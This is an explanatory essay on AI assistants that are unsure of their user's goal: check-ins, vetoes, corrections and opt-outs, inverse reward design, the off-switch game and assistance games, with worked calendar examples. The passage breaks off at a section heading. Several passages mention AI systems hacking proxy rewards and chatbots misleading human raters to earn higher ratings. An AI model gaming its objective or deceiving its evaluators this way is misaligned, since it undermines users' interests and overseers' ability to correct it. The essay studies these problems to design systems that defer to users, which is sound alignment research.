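# Check-ins, corrections and opt-outs for assistants that are unsure what the user wants

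## An assistant that optimises an imperfect objective

An AI assistant is software that acts on a person's behalf, for example by sorting her mail, editing her code or declining her meetings. Many assistants use a division of labour from decision theory. A designer or the user supplies an objective, which scores outcomes, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that scores highest. People find it hard to state everything they care about, so the objective is usually wrong somewhere, and an algorithm that optimises it well will also optimise the parts that are wrong. One response, which a group at the University of California, Berkeley worked out in 2016 and 2017, is to build an assistant that treats the objective as uncertain and looks to the user for better information about it. Such an assistant might ask before it acts, accept a changed plan from the user, or stay out of a whole area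 of her affairs because she told it to.

### Policies, rewards and proxies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. The world is in some state (a calendar with eight meetings on Friday, say), the assistant takes an action (it declines one of them), and the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A policy is the rule by which the assistant chooses an action in each state. A reward function gives every pairing of state and action a number. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that gathers much of the Berkeley work, defines the optimal policy as the one that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards:

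E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. A single-step decision needs only the first term.

The true reward scores outcomes the way the user would want, but nobody has written it down. The proxy reward is the objective the assistant actually works from, whether somebody typed it in or a learning algorithm estimated it from data. Hadfield-Menell distinguishes problems caused by the gap between the two from incompetence. A self-driving car that crashes because its vision system missed an obstacle is incompetent, and better vision would help. A recommender system that fills a feed with polarising material because people click on it already scores well on its proxy.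 Making it more capable would make the error more harmful, partly because people would use it for more important decisions and partly because it would exploit more of the gap.

A written objective leaves things out because its author has particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function for those two. If the robot then meets lava, it may drive straight in, because her function assigns lava an arbitrary value.

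An assistant that learns its objective from behaviour can still end up with an imperfect one. In the thesis's example, a coffee robot's owner picks a drink from a menu each morning. The owner has a weekly calorie budget and usually chooses something rich, but picks a lighter drink on days when they expect to eat a lot of other food. The robot has no way to represent the budget, so it treats the lighter choices as mistakes the owner made while half awake, "corrects" them, and makes rich coffee every day.

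Economists have studied the same difficulty in contracts. The parties may leave out a circumstance because they fail to foresee it, because they judge that drafting a clause would cost more than it is worth, or because they cannot describe it in terms that anyone could later verify. Similarly, a user who types three words to a calendar assistant leaves out details to save effort. Hadfield-Menell also proves that the loss from optimising an incomplete proxy can grow without limit under fairly ordinary conditions: the proxy includes only some of the things the user values, all of those things draw on shared resources, and each extra unit of any one of them adds less value than the unit before. The optimiser then keeps taking resources from the things the proxy omits to increase the things it includes.

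### Clearing Friday

A user tells her assistant: "clear my Friday". The assistant's best plan, by its own scoring, is to decline every meeting. With probability 0.7 she wants a free day, and the plan is worth +10 to her. With probability 0.3 she meant the routine meetings only; the plan loses her a client call, and is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. That last option is the baseline, meaning what happens if the assistant does not act, and the other values are gains or losses against it. The expected value of declining everything is

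0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = +1

so an assistant that has only these two options declines everything. The margin is thin. The plan beats the baseline only while the probability that she wants a free day stays above two thirds. (The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary, but the shape is common enough: a likely modest gain against a less likely and larger loss.)

The 0.7 and the 0.3 together make up the assistant's reward uncertainty, a probability distribution over what the true reward might be, also called a belief. To revise it by Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies the old probability of each candidate reward by the probability of the new observation if that candidate were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that on Thursday afternoon the assistant sees that she has sent the client an agenda for the call. Suppose also that a user who wanted the whole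 day free would do this with probability 0.2, and a user who meant only the routine meetings with probability 0.8. The products are 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. After rescaling, the probability that she wants a free day falls to about 0.37, and declining everything is now worth about −8.9, which reverses the assistant's decision.

That calculation depends on the 0.2 and the 0.8, which come from a model of how users behave. If the model were poor, the same arithmetic would move the belief just as strongly in the wrong direction. Current work still updates beliefs this way. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot that helps a person build a shape out of blocks keeps a belief over the possible target shapes and updates it after each of the person's moves.

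An assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants can change its decision only if more evidence about this might arrive before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recalls a standard result: an agent that cannot learn anything more about its reward behaves exactly as it would if it replaced its distribution over rewards with the average. On Friday, an assistant that treats the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 as final acts just like one that is certain the plan is worth +1, and the client call is dropped in both cases.

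### Check-in, veto, correction, opt-out

A check-in is a pause in which the assistant asks a question or proposes an action, then waits for a reply. Examples are "Do you want the whole day free?" and "I'm about to decline all eight meetings, including the client call. Go ahead?" The assistant initiates the check-in, and answering takes some of the user's attention even when her answer is yes.

A veto is the user's refusal of one proposed action. If she vetoes declining all eight meetings, her calendar stays as it was and the outcome is worth 0. She keeps the client call, but also the routine meetings she wanted to drop. A veto is rather weak evidence of what she wants, because it counts against this plan, perhaps only slightly, and doesn't identify a better one. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models users who accept or reject an assistant's proposals, where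 acceptance puts the proposal into effect and rejection leaves everything unchanged. In this model, a user may reject a good proposal because it is too much work to check, and for a given gain in value, she is less likely to accept a proposal the further it departs from the current state. Her veto might therefore mean only that she has no time to check eight cancellations.

With a correction, the user changes the assistant's action or plan to show it what to do instead, in this case to decline every meeting except the client call. Zhu and colleagues' general set-up lets the user ignore a proposal and make her own edit, but the response model they analyse includes only acceptance and rejection. A correction gives her a better Friday than a veto does. It also gives the assistant more evidence of what she wants, because it shows that she wants to keep the client call but not the other meetings.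 However, it takes her more effort, because she has to spot the error and provide the fix.

The user can veto or correct the assistant without waiting for a check-in. For example, she might step in when she sees it starting on the calendar.

An opt-out is a standing refusal. When the user says "Stop managing my calendar", the assistant's policy no longer applies to calendar decisions, and they return to the baseline next Friday and every Friday after that until she changes her mind. The assistant can still sort her mail. It is unclear from an opt-out what she thought of the plan for this particular Friday. She may have hated it, or she may have liked it well enough but prefer to run her own diary.

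Two other kinds of control are easy to run together with these. A rating that she gives afterwards, such as a thumbs-down on Friday evening, arrives when the client call is already lost. Ratings and comparisons are a common source of data for learning a reward function, and they may well improve the proxy for next time, but they do not let her stop or change the plan in front of her. An off switch for the whole system does stop the plan, along with the mail sorting and everything else the assistant was doing. (The name of *The Off-Switch Game* can mislead here. In that model the robot announces one action, and the human either lets it proceed or switches the robot off for a value of 0, which makes the press of the switch closer to a veto on this vocabulary.)

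### The claim and where it came from

This section examines the claim that an assistant unsure of the true reward has its own reason to offer the user check-ins, corrections and opt-outs, without an added rule of obedience. The assistant aims at the true reward, and the user's response is evidence of it because she knows something about that reward that the assistant does not. Letting her respond therefore raises the expected value of what the assistant does, by the assistant's own estimate. An assistant defers when it lets the user's decision replace its own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the incentive to defer to uncertainty about her preferences and the assumption that she is good at choosing in line with them. If either is missing, the incentive can vanish. Their argument concerns the refusal of a single proposed action, but an opt-out covers decisions that have not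 come up yet, so the case for respecting it needs further steps.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games, the family of models this argument belongs to, "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He saw near-term benefits in building systems this way, but he thought statistical inference at the time could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough for systems powerful enough to be a serious threat. He did not offer the models as a recipe for making such systems safe.

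The worry behind the claim is much older. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who starts a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure its purpose is the one they "really desire". The idea of an assistant that reasons about what its user wants came separately, from more practical work on office software. At Microsoft Research, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues built probabilistic models that inferred a software user's needs from her background, actions and queries (*The Lumiere Project*, 1998, posted online in 2013). According to Microsoft's page on the paper, the prototypes became the basis for parts of the Office Assistant in Office '97.

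Soon after, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) illustrated its principles with LookOut, a calendar assistant for scheduling and managing meetings. Course slides from the University of British Columbia describe Horvitz's rule for deciding whether to act automatically. If p is the probability that the user has the goal in question, the expected utility of acting is p times its utility when she has the goal plus (1 − p) times its utility when she does not. The system compares this with the same sum for inaction. With p = 0.7 and utilities of +10 and −20, the expected utility of acting is Friday's +1.

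Fern, Natarajan and colleagues then offered a general theory of help with an unknown goal in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2007). Their assistant watches a person work toward a goal it cannot observe and picks actions to reduce her total effort. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) named the model the hidden-goal Markov decision process. They also studied a restricted version in which the user accepts help when it is useful and can easily ignore it otherwise, which gives her an almost effortless veto. In the fuller treatment that Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) published under the 2007 title, the user and assistant take turns and share the same rewards, and the assistant can always do nothing. They tested the approach in two game-like environments with human subjects and on finding the right folder on a desktop computer, and report that it cut users' effort substantially in all three.

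*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first formal assistance game and treated the hidden-goal model as a special case of it. Fern and colleagues had modelled the human as a part of the environment with fixed habits, whereas the Berkeley model makes her a player who may go out of her way to teach. *The Off-Switch Game* then applied the approach to refusal. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had tried to adjust an agent's utility function so that it would permit shutdown and otherwise behave as before. In the Berkeley group's reading, this achieved at best an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Uncertainty about the reward could instead give the agent a positive incentive to leave the switch working. This approach left open where a figure like Friday's 0.7 should come from, and in 2017 *Inverse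 Reward Design* proposed deriving such figures from the stated objective, read as evidence of what its author wanted.

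## Inverse reward design, or the stated objective as evidence

People who write an objective for a machine usually check it in a few situations and stop when the behaviour looks right. A robot that uses inverse reward design therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, since the designer would be more likely to choose that function for that setting under some true rewards than others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how a listener understands "some of the apples are red". The phrase allows for all of them being red, but the listener infers that some are not, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

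A proxy is evidence only about behaviour in the setting it was designed for. Alice's function is good evidence that she wants the robot to stay off the grass, because otherwise she would have seen it take long detours around the lawn and changed the numbers. She never considered lava, so the function is no evidence of how she wants the robot to treat it.

### From proxy to posterior

The central assumption is that a designer is likely to pick a proxy to the extent that optimising it leads to high true reward in the training environment. To turn this into a formula, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues restrict themselves to rewards that are weighted sums of features. The features φ(ξ) of a path ξ might count the grass cells it crosses and the steps it takes, and the weights w set how much each feature matters, so that the path's reward is w·φ(ξ). Write w* for the true weights, w̃ for the weights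 Alice wrote down and M̃ for the training environment. Then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w*·φ(ξ) ] )

where ξ is the path the robot takes in M̃ when it optimises Alice's proxy. The number β expresses how good a reward designer the robot assumes Alice to be. At β = 0 she picks proxies at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the robot's belief about the true weights after it has seen the proxy:

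P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp( β · w·φ̃ ) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, the belief before seeing the proxy, and φ̃ is the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training.

The normalising constant, Z(w), is hard to compute. It sums exp(β · w·φ) over every proxy Alice could have written, possibly infinitely many, and the robot has to solve a separate planning problem for each one to find the behaviour it would have led to. The robot can't leave Z(w) out, because it differs between candidates. Without it, any proxy would seem to strongly support a candidate that gave high reward to every possible path.

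Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a random sample of proxies. The other sums over paths instead of proxies, which amounts to acting as if Alice had demonstrated the proxy's training behaviour β times and inferring her reward from those demonstrations, an older technique called inverse reinforcement learning. The better the robot thinks Alice is at writing rewards, the more of these imagined demonstrations it counts.

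### Two candidates for lava

Suppose Alice can write only two proxies, one that penalises grass and one that ignores it. If she dislikes grass, the behaviour that the first proxy produces on the training map is worth 8 to her and the behaviour from the second is worth 5. With β = 1, she writes the first with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁵), or about 0.95. If she liked grass and the two values were swapped, that probability would be about 0.05. A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely would therefore raise its probability that Alice dislikes grass from 0.5 to about 0.95 after receiving the proxy that penalises it.

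Now take two candidates that agree about grass. Candidate A also penalises lava, and candidate B treats lava like dirt. No path on the training map touches lava, so the two behaviours are worth 8 and 5 under both candidates, and both give Alice's proxy the same probability, 0.95. If the robot gave candidate A a probability of 0.3 beforehand, its belief afterwards is

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.3

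The posterior on lava stays at the prior, whatever the value of β or the lava weight in Alice's proxy.

So the method only partly explains where a figure like Friday's 0.7 should come from. It separates the questions the stated objective settles from those it leaves open, and somebody still has to choose a prior for the open ones. If the user set up her calendar assistant in a week of internal meetings, her instructions show how she weighs internal meetings, but they don't change the assistant's prior probability that she would give up a client call.

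### Planning with a belief instead of a reward

Having a belief over rewards does not by itself make the robot careful. The result that *The Off-Switch Game* recalls, that an agent with nothing more to learn acts on its average reward, takes one line to derive. If the robot gives probability pᵢ to each candidate reward Rᵢ, the expected value of a path is

p₁R₁(ξ) + p₂R₂(ξ) + … = R̄(ξ)

where R̄ is the weighted average of the candidates, so the robot simply takes the best path for R̄. To see what this does in Lavaland, add a candidate C under which lava is a prize. Say that a lava cell is worth −20 under A, 0 under B and +20 under C, and that each has probability one third. The average is 0. A robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava to save one step, exactly as it would have done had it taken a lava-neutral proxy literally. A lopsided prior could shift the average and so the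 route, but the spread of the belief would still play no part. For the spread to matter, the robot has to be cautious about it or be able to learn more before it commits itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose caution. Their robot draws a sample of weights from its posterior and takes the path that does best under the worst of them:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of ( min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ) )

With A, B and C in the sample, the worst value of a lava cell is −20, and the robot goes around the lava. It can take the minimum once for the whole path or separately at each step. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, since a different candidate can supply the worst case at each cell. It also performed considerably better in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of sampling, because the stepwise version needs only one sampled candidate that gives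 lava a low value, while the whole-path version needs a single candidate that captures the worst case for every terrain.

Unlike expected-reward planning, worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose one action scores 10 under one candidate reward and 4 under another, while a second action scores 3 and 5. The worst cases are 4 and 3, so the robot picks the first action. If we instead measure scores relative to the second action, by subtracting its score under each candidate, the first action scores 7 and −1 and the second scores 0 and 0. The worst cases are now −1 and 0, so the robot picks the second action. The choice changes even though each candidate still ranks the two actions in the same order, because subtracting the scores moved the zero point. Where zero lies in a set of features is usually an accident of how someone encoded them.

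The 2017 paper compares three reference points. If the starting state counts as zero under every candidate reward function, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly. If the average features from training count as zero, it tends to fall back on behaviour like what the designer saw. The third option scores each path against all the other available paths under the same candidate. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) considers similar options, taking the worst case per state or per trajectory, or comparing each state with some baseline features.

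This kind of caution has drawbacks. On Friday, if doing nothing scores zero, declining every meeting scores +10 under one candidate and −20 under the other, so a worst-case assistant leaves the calendar alone. It would do the same if the chance of the bad case were 0.01 instead of 0.3, because the minimum score doesn't depend on the probabilities. (This assumes the bad candidate appears in the sample. A candidate with probability 0.01 appears in about 63% of samples of 100, so the assistant's caution would depend partly on luck.) The assistant also treats good surprises like bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unforeseen pot of gold as firmly as it would avoid lava.

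A recent variant puts a number on how far to trust the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r over the states and actions that some known reference policy visits. Their agent then maximises its reward under the worst function that fits this assumption. They prove that the resulting policy π improves on the reference policy, in true reward, by at least

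r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

where g is the policy's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the reference policy scores 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their time over states and actions. At r = 1 the penalty vanishes and the agent can trust the proxy. At r = 0.6 the second square root has to stay below three quarters of g before the guarantee is worth anything. The reference policy plays the part of the baseline here, and Alice's difficulty with lava comes back in a new form. Where the reference policy never goes, the correlation constrains nothing, the worst case is unboundedly bad, and the guarantee excludes any policy that goes there. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than an earlier method, which penalises departures from the reference policy but trusts one fixed proxy, across five test environments.

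### What happened in Lavaland

Lavaland is a grid on which a simulated robot moves in four directions towards a target. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that ran inverse reward design, using either approximation of Z(w), and then planned for the worst case. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

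In the side-effect condition, the robot has a feature that marks lava, but the proxy's weight on that feature is uninformative because any weight would have produced the same behaviour in training. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot has two sensors that agree about every terrain in training. On the test maps, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other, so a robot that follows the proxy literally may head straight for it. A reward based on either sensor would explain the training behaviour equally well, and worst-case planning sends the robot to the target on which both sensors agree. In both conditions, inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that touched lava.

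In the harder condition, the robot has no feature for lava. Each cell yields 50 raw readings whose distribution depends on the terrain. The designer, who has forgotten that lava might exist, wants +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She can use 1,000 sample cells to fit a linear function from the readings to these values. The robot then avoided lava about as successfully as in the easier conditions, because rewards that would implicitly penalise lava fitted the training map as well as hers did. She can instead train a classifier to name the terrain and attach her values to the names. Every method did worse with the classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because the training behaviour now depended on the labels, which are not a linear function of the readings,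 yet the behaviour had to be explained with a linear reward. Slides from a talk by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show lava shares from 0.03 to 0.68 across the conditions and methods.

These are encouraging results on a small problem. No human wrote a reward for the experiment, and the only comparison is with a literal optimiser, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the inference from the effect of the caution. A robot that avoided any terrain it had not met in training might have done as well in the side-effect condition.

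### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose to remedy the pot of gold by using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer next. In his interview on AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell called inverse reward design an example of an assistance game, and the label fits better once the designer and the machine take turns.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses a flight-shopping agent to show why agents need to ask questions. Alice wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first penalises only the price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she has finished. But she saw nothing in the training set to remind her of night flights, and the next time the agent buys one. Her final proxy reward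 function shows only that the $7 flight was the best on offer. To learn more, the agent has to ask her to compare options that are not the best. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would choose a $6 flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so the agent can infer that she cares about night flights.

Their system picks the question with the highest expected information gain, the one whose answer should narrow its belief the most. They tested it on flight shopping and a navigation task, and measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and questions picked by the system lowered it further. Mindermann and colleagues planned with the average of the posterior,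 so the gain came from learning rather than caution. But the answers came from a simulated designer who erred in exactly the way the inference assumed, with the same β, and real designers may err differently.

Choosing between reward functions on a map without lava can't reveal what Alice thinks of lava, as Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge. The system can instead choose the map. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the task was to merge an autonomous car into the leftmost lane, and the system searched a large collection of simulated traffic scenes for the one where the designer's next revision of the reward would be most informative. With simulated designers, this method produced better rewards than showing them random scenes or the most crowded ones. The useful scenes often looked unremarkable, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward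 made the autonomous car crash.

He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds. The informative scenes led to the fewest violations, on average, from a list of seven faults such as colliding or leaving the road. They also exposed near misses that were not on the list. This approach avoids the lava problem if lava appears somewhere in the collection, but it cannot reveal a situation that nobody put into the simulator.

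Asking people for less at a time can also help. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each training environment, instead of the usual practice of tuning one reward until it works in all of them. Inverse reward design then combines the separate rewards, treating each as evidence only about behaviour in its own environment. In two studies with 30 and 60 participants, recruited online, people took 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting rewards led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The participants were copying a path the researchers showed them, which is easier than deciding what one wants.

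The advantage depends on being able to split the problem into simpler pieces. Ratner and colleagues varied how many of five terrain features appeared in each environment. The two approaches performed about equally when every environment contained all five features and when each contained only two. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. In the first study, when a participant had tuned a single reward for all the environments, treating that reward as evidence reduced regret compared with taking it literally, even without any worst-case planning. This is the best sign in these studies that the inference works on proxies people actually wrote.

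In a related approach, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the stated proxy and learns a correction to it from human preferences between pairs of trajectories. Training pushes the correction towards zero if the proxy ranks a pair as the person does, but if the proxy gets the ranking wrong, training holds the correction near zero only on the preferred trajectory, so that it mostly changes the reward for the other one. Training weakens both effects over time in case the proxy is worse than assumed.

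All of this assumes a designer who expects to spend time working on rewards. An end user who only wants Friday kept free has less patience for questions.

### When the true reward is not among the candidates

Bayesian inference redistributes probability among the candidate rewards it starts with. If none of them is close to the true reward, more evidence will make the assistant more confident in a wrong answer. The user might have wanted her Friday meetings moved to Thursday, but an assistant that considers only "free day" and "routine meetings only" will treat everything she does as evidence for one or the other.

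Mindermann and colleagues tested this by giving the simulated designer a true reward that included interactions between features, so that the value of one depended on the level of another, while the inference assumed a simple weighted sum. The resulting belief was concentrated on few candidates (low entropy) but led to high regret in new environments. When they widened the candidates to include the interactions, the system did well, even though its questions still offered the designer only simple weighted sums. The designer's answers had contained information about the interactions, but the narrower set of candidates could not represent it.

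This weakness matters more than the others because it disables the safeguards. If the robot considers the wrong candidate rewards, the worst case among them may not be bad enough to make it cautious, and if its belief is concentrated, it has little reason to ask or defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a Lavaland robot that sees terrain as red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of those values comes close to what Alice wants. The guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove also holds only if the true reward is in their set. The model of the designer can be wrong too. The 2017 version treats her mistakes as random and independent, but a designer who forgets lava once will probably forget it on every map.

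### What a fixed proxy would have to contain

A better initial objective might make check-ins and corrections unnecessary. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine how much a designer would have to put into such an objective. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy that the designer fixed in advance and that scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. An agent that picks its policy without any information does no harm; a robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over. But an agent that competently optimises a reward unrelated to the designer's may rearrange the world in ways she would hate. Performance counts as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two agents.

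They prove that a proxy which keeps the agent above the threshold must carry at least

(1/p) · D

bits of information about the true reward. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here between the threshold and (roughly) the value of optimising an unrelated reward. It grows with the number of bits needed to single out one safe outcome. To find p, take for each outcome the average chance, over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and pick the highest. The factor 1/p enters because a safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

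How alarming this is depends on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, a value of 0.001 for the unrelated reward, and p of one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which hardly looks prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger totals for a coding agent by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent across outcomes, so learning the value of one gives no information about another. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Human preferences surely have more structure than that, and inverse reward design relies on such structure when it assumes that the reward is a weighted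 sum of features.

Within its assumptions, though, the result also applies to some uncertain assistants. An assistant that infers a posterior from the stated objective and optimises its average is still maximising a fixed proxy, built from what the designer told it at the start. Marklund and colleagues see two remedies. The first is to limit how hard the agent optimises. They prove that, under a mild condition, however few bits the designer supplies, some proxy combined with a sufficiently strong pull towards the harmless, uninformed policies does better than those policies alone. The second is to keep updating the objective while the agent acts, using the designer's feedback, her answers to questions about outcomes the agent is unsure of, and evidence of her wishes in the environment. They leave open when such updating would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

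## Assistance games, or learning the user's goal while helping

An assistance game models the second remedy that Marklund and colleagues suggest, which is to keep updating the objective while the agent acts. A user and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward. Only the user knows the reward, so the assistant has to infer it from her actions at the same time as it helps her.

### The formal game

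The 2016 game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), has these parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward if the parameter is θ
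- P₀(s₀, θ), the prior over the starting state and the parameter
- γ, the discount factor

The game starts with a state and a parameter θ drawn from a prior, P₀. The human and the robot both know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions, and then see each other's action. They receive the same reward. The robot can base its choices on past states and actions, but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ.

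In the Friday example, θ is the true reading of "clear my Friday", and the prior probabilities of the two readings are 0.7 and 0.3. The user's actions include sending an agenda and answering a question, and the assistant's include declining a meeting, asking and waiting. Asking is an action like any other, and it is worth taking if the user's reply leads to a better Friday. The off-switch game is a very small game of this kind.

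The robot always aims to earn reward for the human. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it makes her coffee but doesn't start wanting coffee itself. Because they share the reward, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though no one has specified teaching or learning as a goal.

### Planning over beliefs

The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. In general, cooperative games with private information are extremely hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. CIRL is easier because θ is the human's only secret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees whatever both players can see and instructs them both. Each round goes as follows:

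1. The coordinator has a belief b, which gives each θ a probability.
2. It picks an action for the robot. For the human it picks a rule δ, which assigns an action to every possible θ.
3. The human looks up her own θ in the rule and acts.
4. The coordinator sees her action, rules out every θ for which the rule prescribed a different one, and rescales the remaining probabilities.

The coordinator is a single decision-maker who can't see part of the state. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The value of being in state s with belief b is

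V(s, b) = max over δ and aᴿ of E[ R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) + γV(s′, b′) ]

where s′ and b′ are the next state and belief. The second term is where information pays off. An action with a lower immediate reward can still be the best one if it leads to a belief that allows better decisions later. The solution also shows that the robot doesn't need to remember the whole history. Some best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

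This still takes a lot of computation. Even with two candidate rewards, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, and a plan has to cover all the beliefs that might arise. The number of rules for the human also grows exponentially with the number of candidates. With 3 actions and 20 candidates, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Once the robot's plan is fixed, a planner can find her best action for each θ separately. The method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

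The coordinator is hypothetical because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, nobody can program a person to follow her half of an agreed plan. Most practical work therefore fixes a model of how the human behaves and looks only for the robot's best response. Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, showed that this problem is also a POMDP, with θ as a hidden part of the state. The robot no longer has to plan the human's actions, but the quality of its own plan depends on how accurately the model predicts her behaviour.

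### Waiting, asking and committing

Suppose it is Thursday morning and the assistant has more options than before. Seven of the eight Friday meetings are routine, and the user wants to skip them whether or not she wants a free day. The assistant is unsure only about the eighth, a client call. Declining the seven and keeping the call is worth +6 if she wants a free day and +8 if she doesn't.

| Plan | She wants a free day (0.7) | She meant routine meetings only (0.3) | Expected value |
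|---|---|---|---|
| Decline all eight now | +10 | −20 | 1.0 |
| Decline seven and keep the call | +6 | +8 | 6.6 |
| Decline seven, then wait for evidence about the call | +9.2 | +2.4 | 7.16 |
| Decline seven and ask about the call | +10 | +8 | 9.4, less the cost of asking |

In the third plan, on Thursday evening the assistant cancels the call unless the user has sent the client an agenda. As before, she sends one with probability 0.2 if she wants a free day and 0.8 if she doesn't. So if she wants a free day, the plan is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 on average. Waiting is better than keeping the call if the delay reduces the plan's value by less than 0.56 (the client may resent a late cancellation). Asking is better than waiting if interrupting the user reduces the value of asking by less than 2.24.

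The assistant keeps the call for now because it can still cancel it later, and it doesn't ask about the routine meetings because the answer wouldn't change its plan. It does this without being given a rule about asking questions or avoiding irreversible steps. Shah and colleagues argue for assistance on the grounds that questions, deferral and reversible steps all come out of one optimisation.

The more usual approach is to learn a reward first and optimise it afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special case of their game, with a learning phase and then a deployment phase in which the robot acts alone. In deployment the robot can learn nothing more, so it acts on its average estimate of the reward. On Friday, such an assistant would decline the seven, keep the call and get 6.6. It could have asked about client calls during the learning phase, but only if somebody had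 known then that the question would matter. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) similarly complain in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that people often define rewards and collect demonstrations before training begins, when they know least about what would help.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots to produce replies that human raters prefer. The raters score single replies, so the training discourages a chatbot from asking a clarifying question that would only help two turns later. Raters also make mistakes, and a chatbot can get higher ratings by misleading them. An assistance game removes this incentive because the assistant's objective is the true reward, not the rating.

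That is true of the game, but anyone building the assistant still has to compute the reward during training, and the result is a proxy. Separating the phases also does no harm when there is little to learn along the way. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that supervised learning, which trains a system on labelled examples, is itself a language for specifying goals and works well for labelling images. A system can also alternate between learning and acting, which recovers some of the benefit without planning over every possible belief.

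### Why a user might teach

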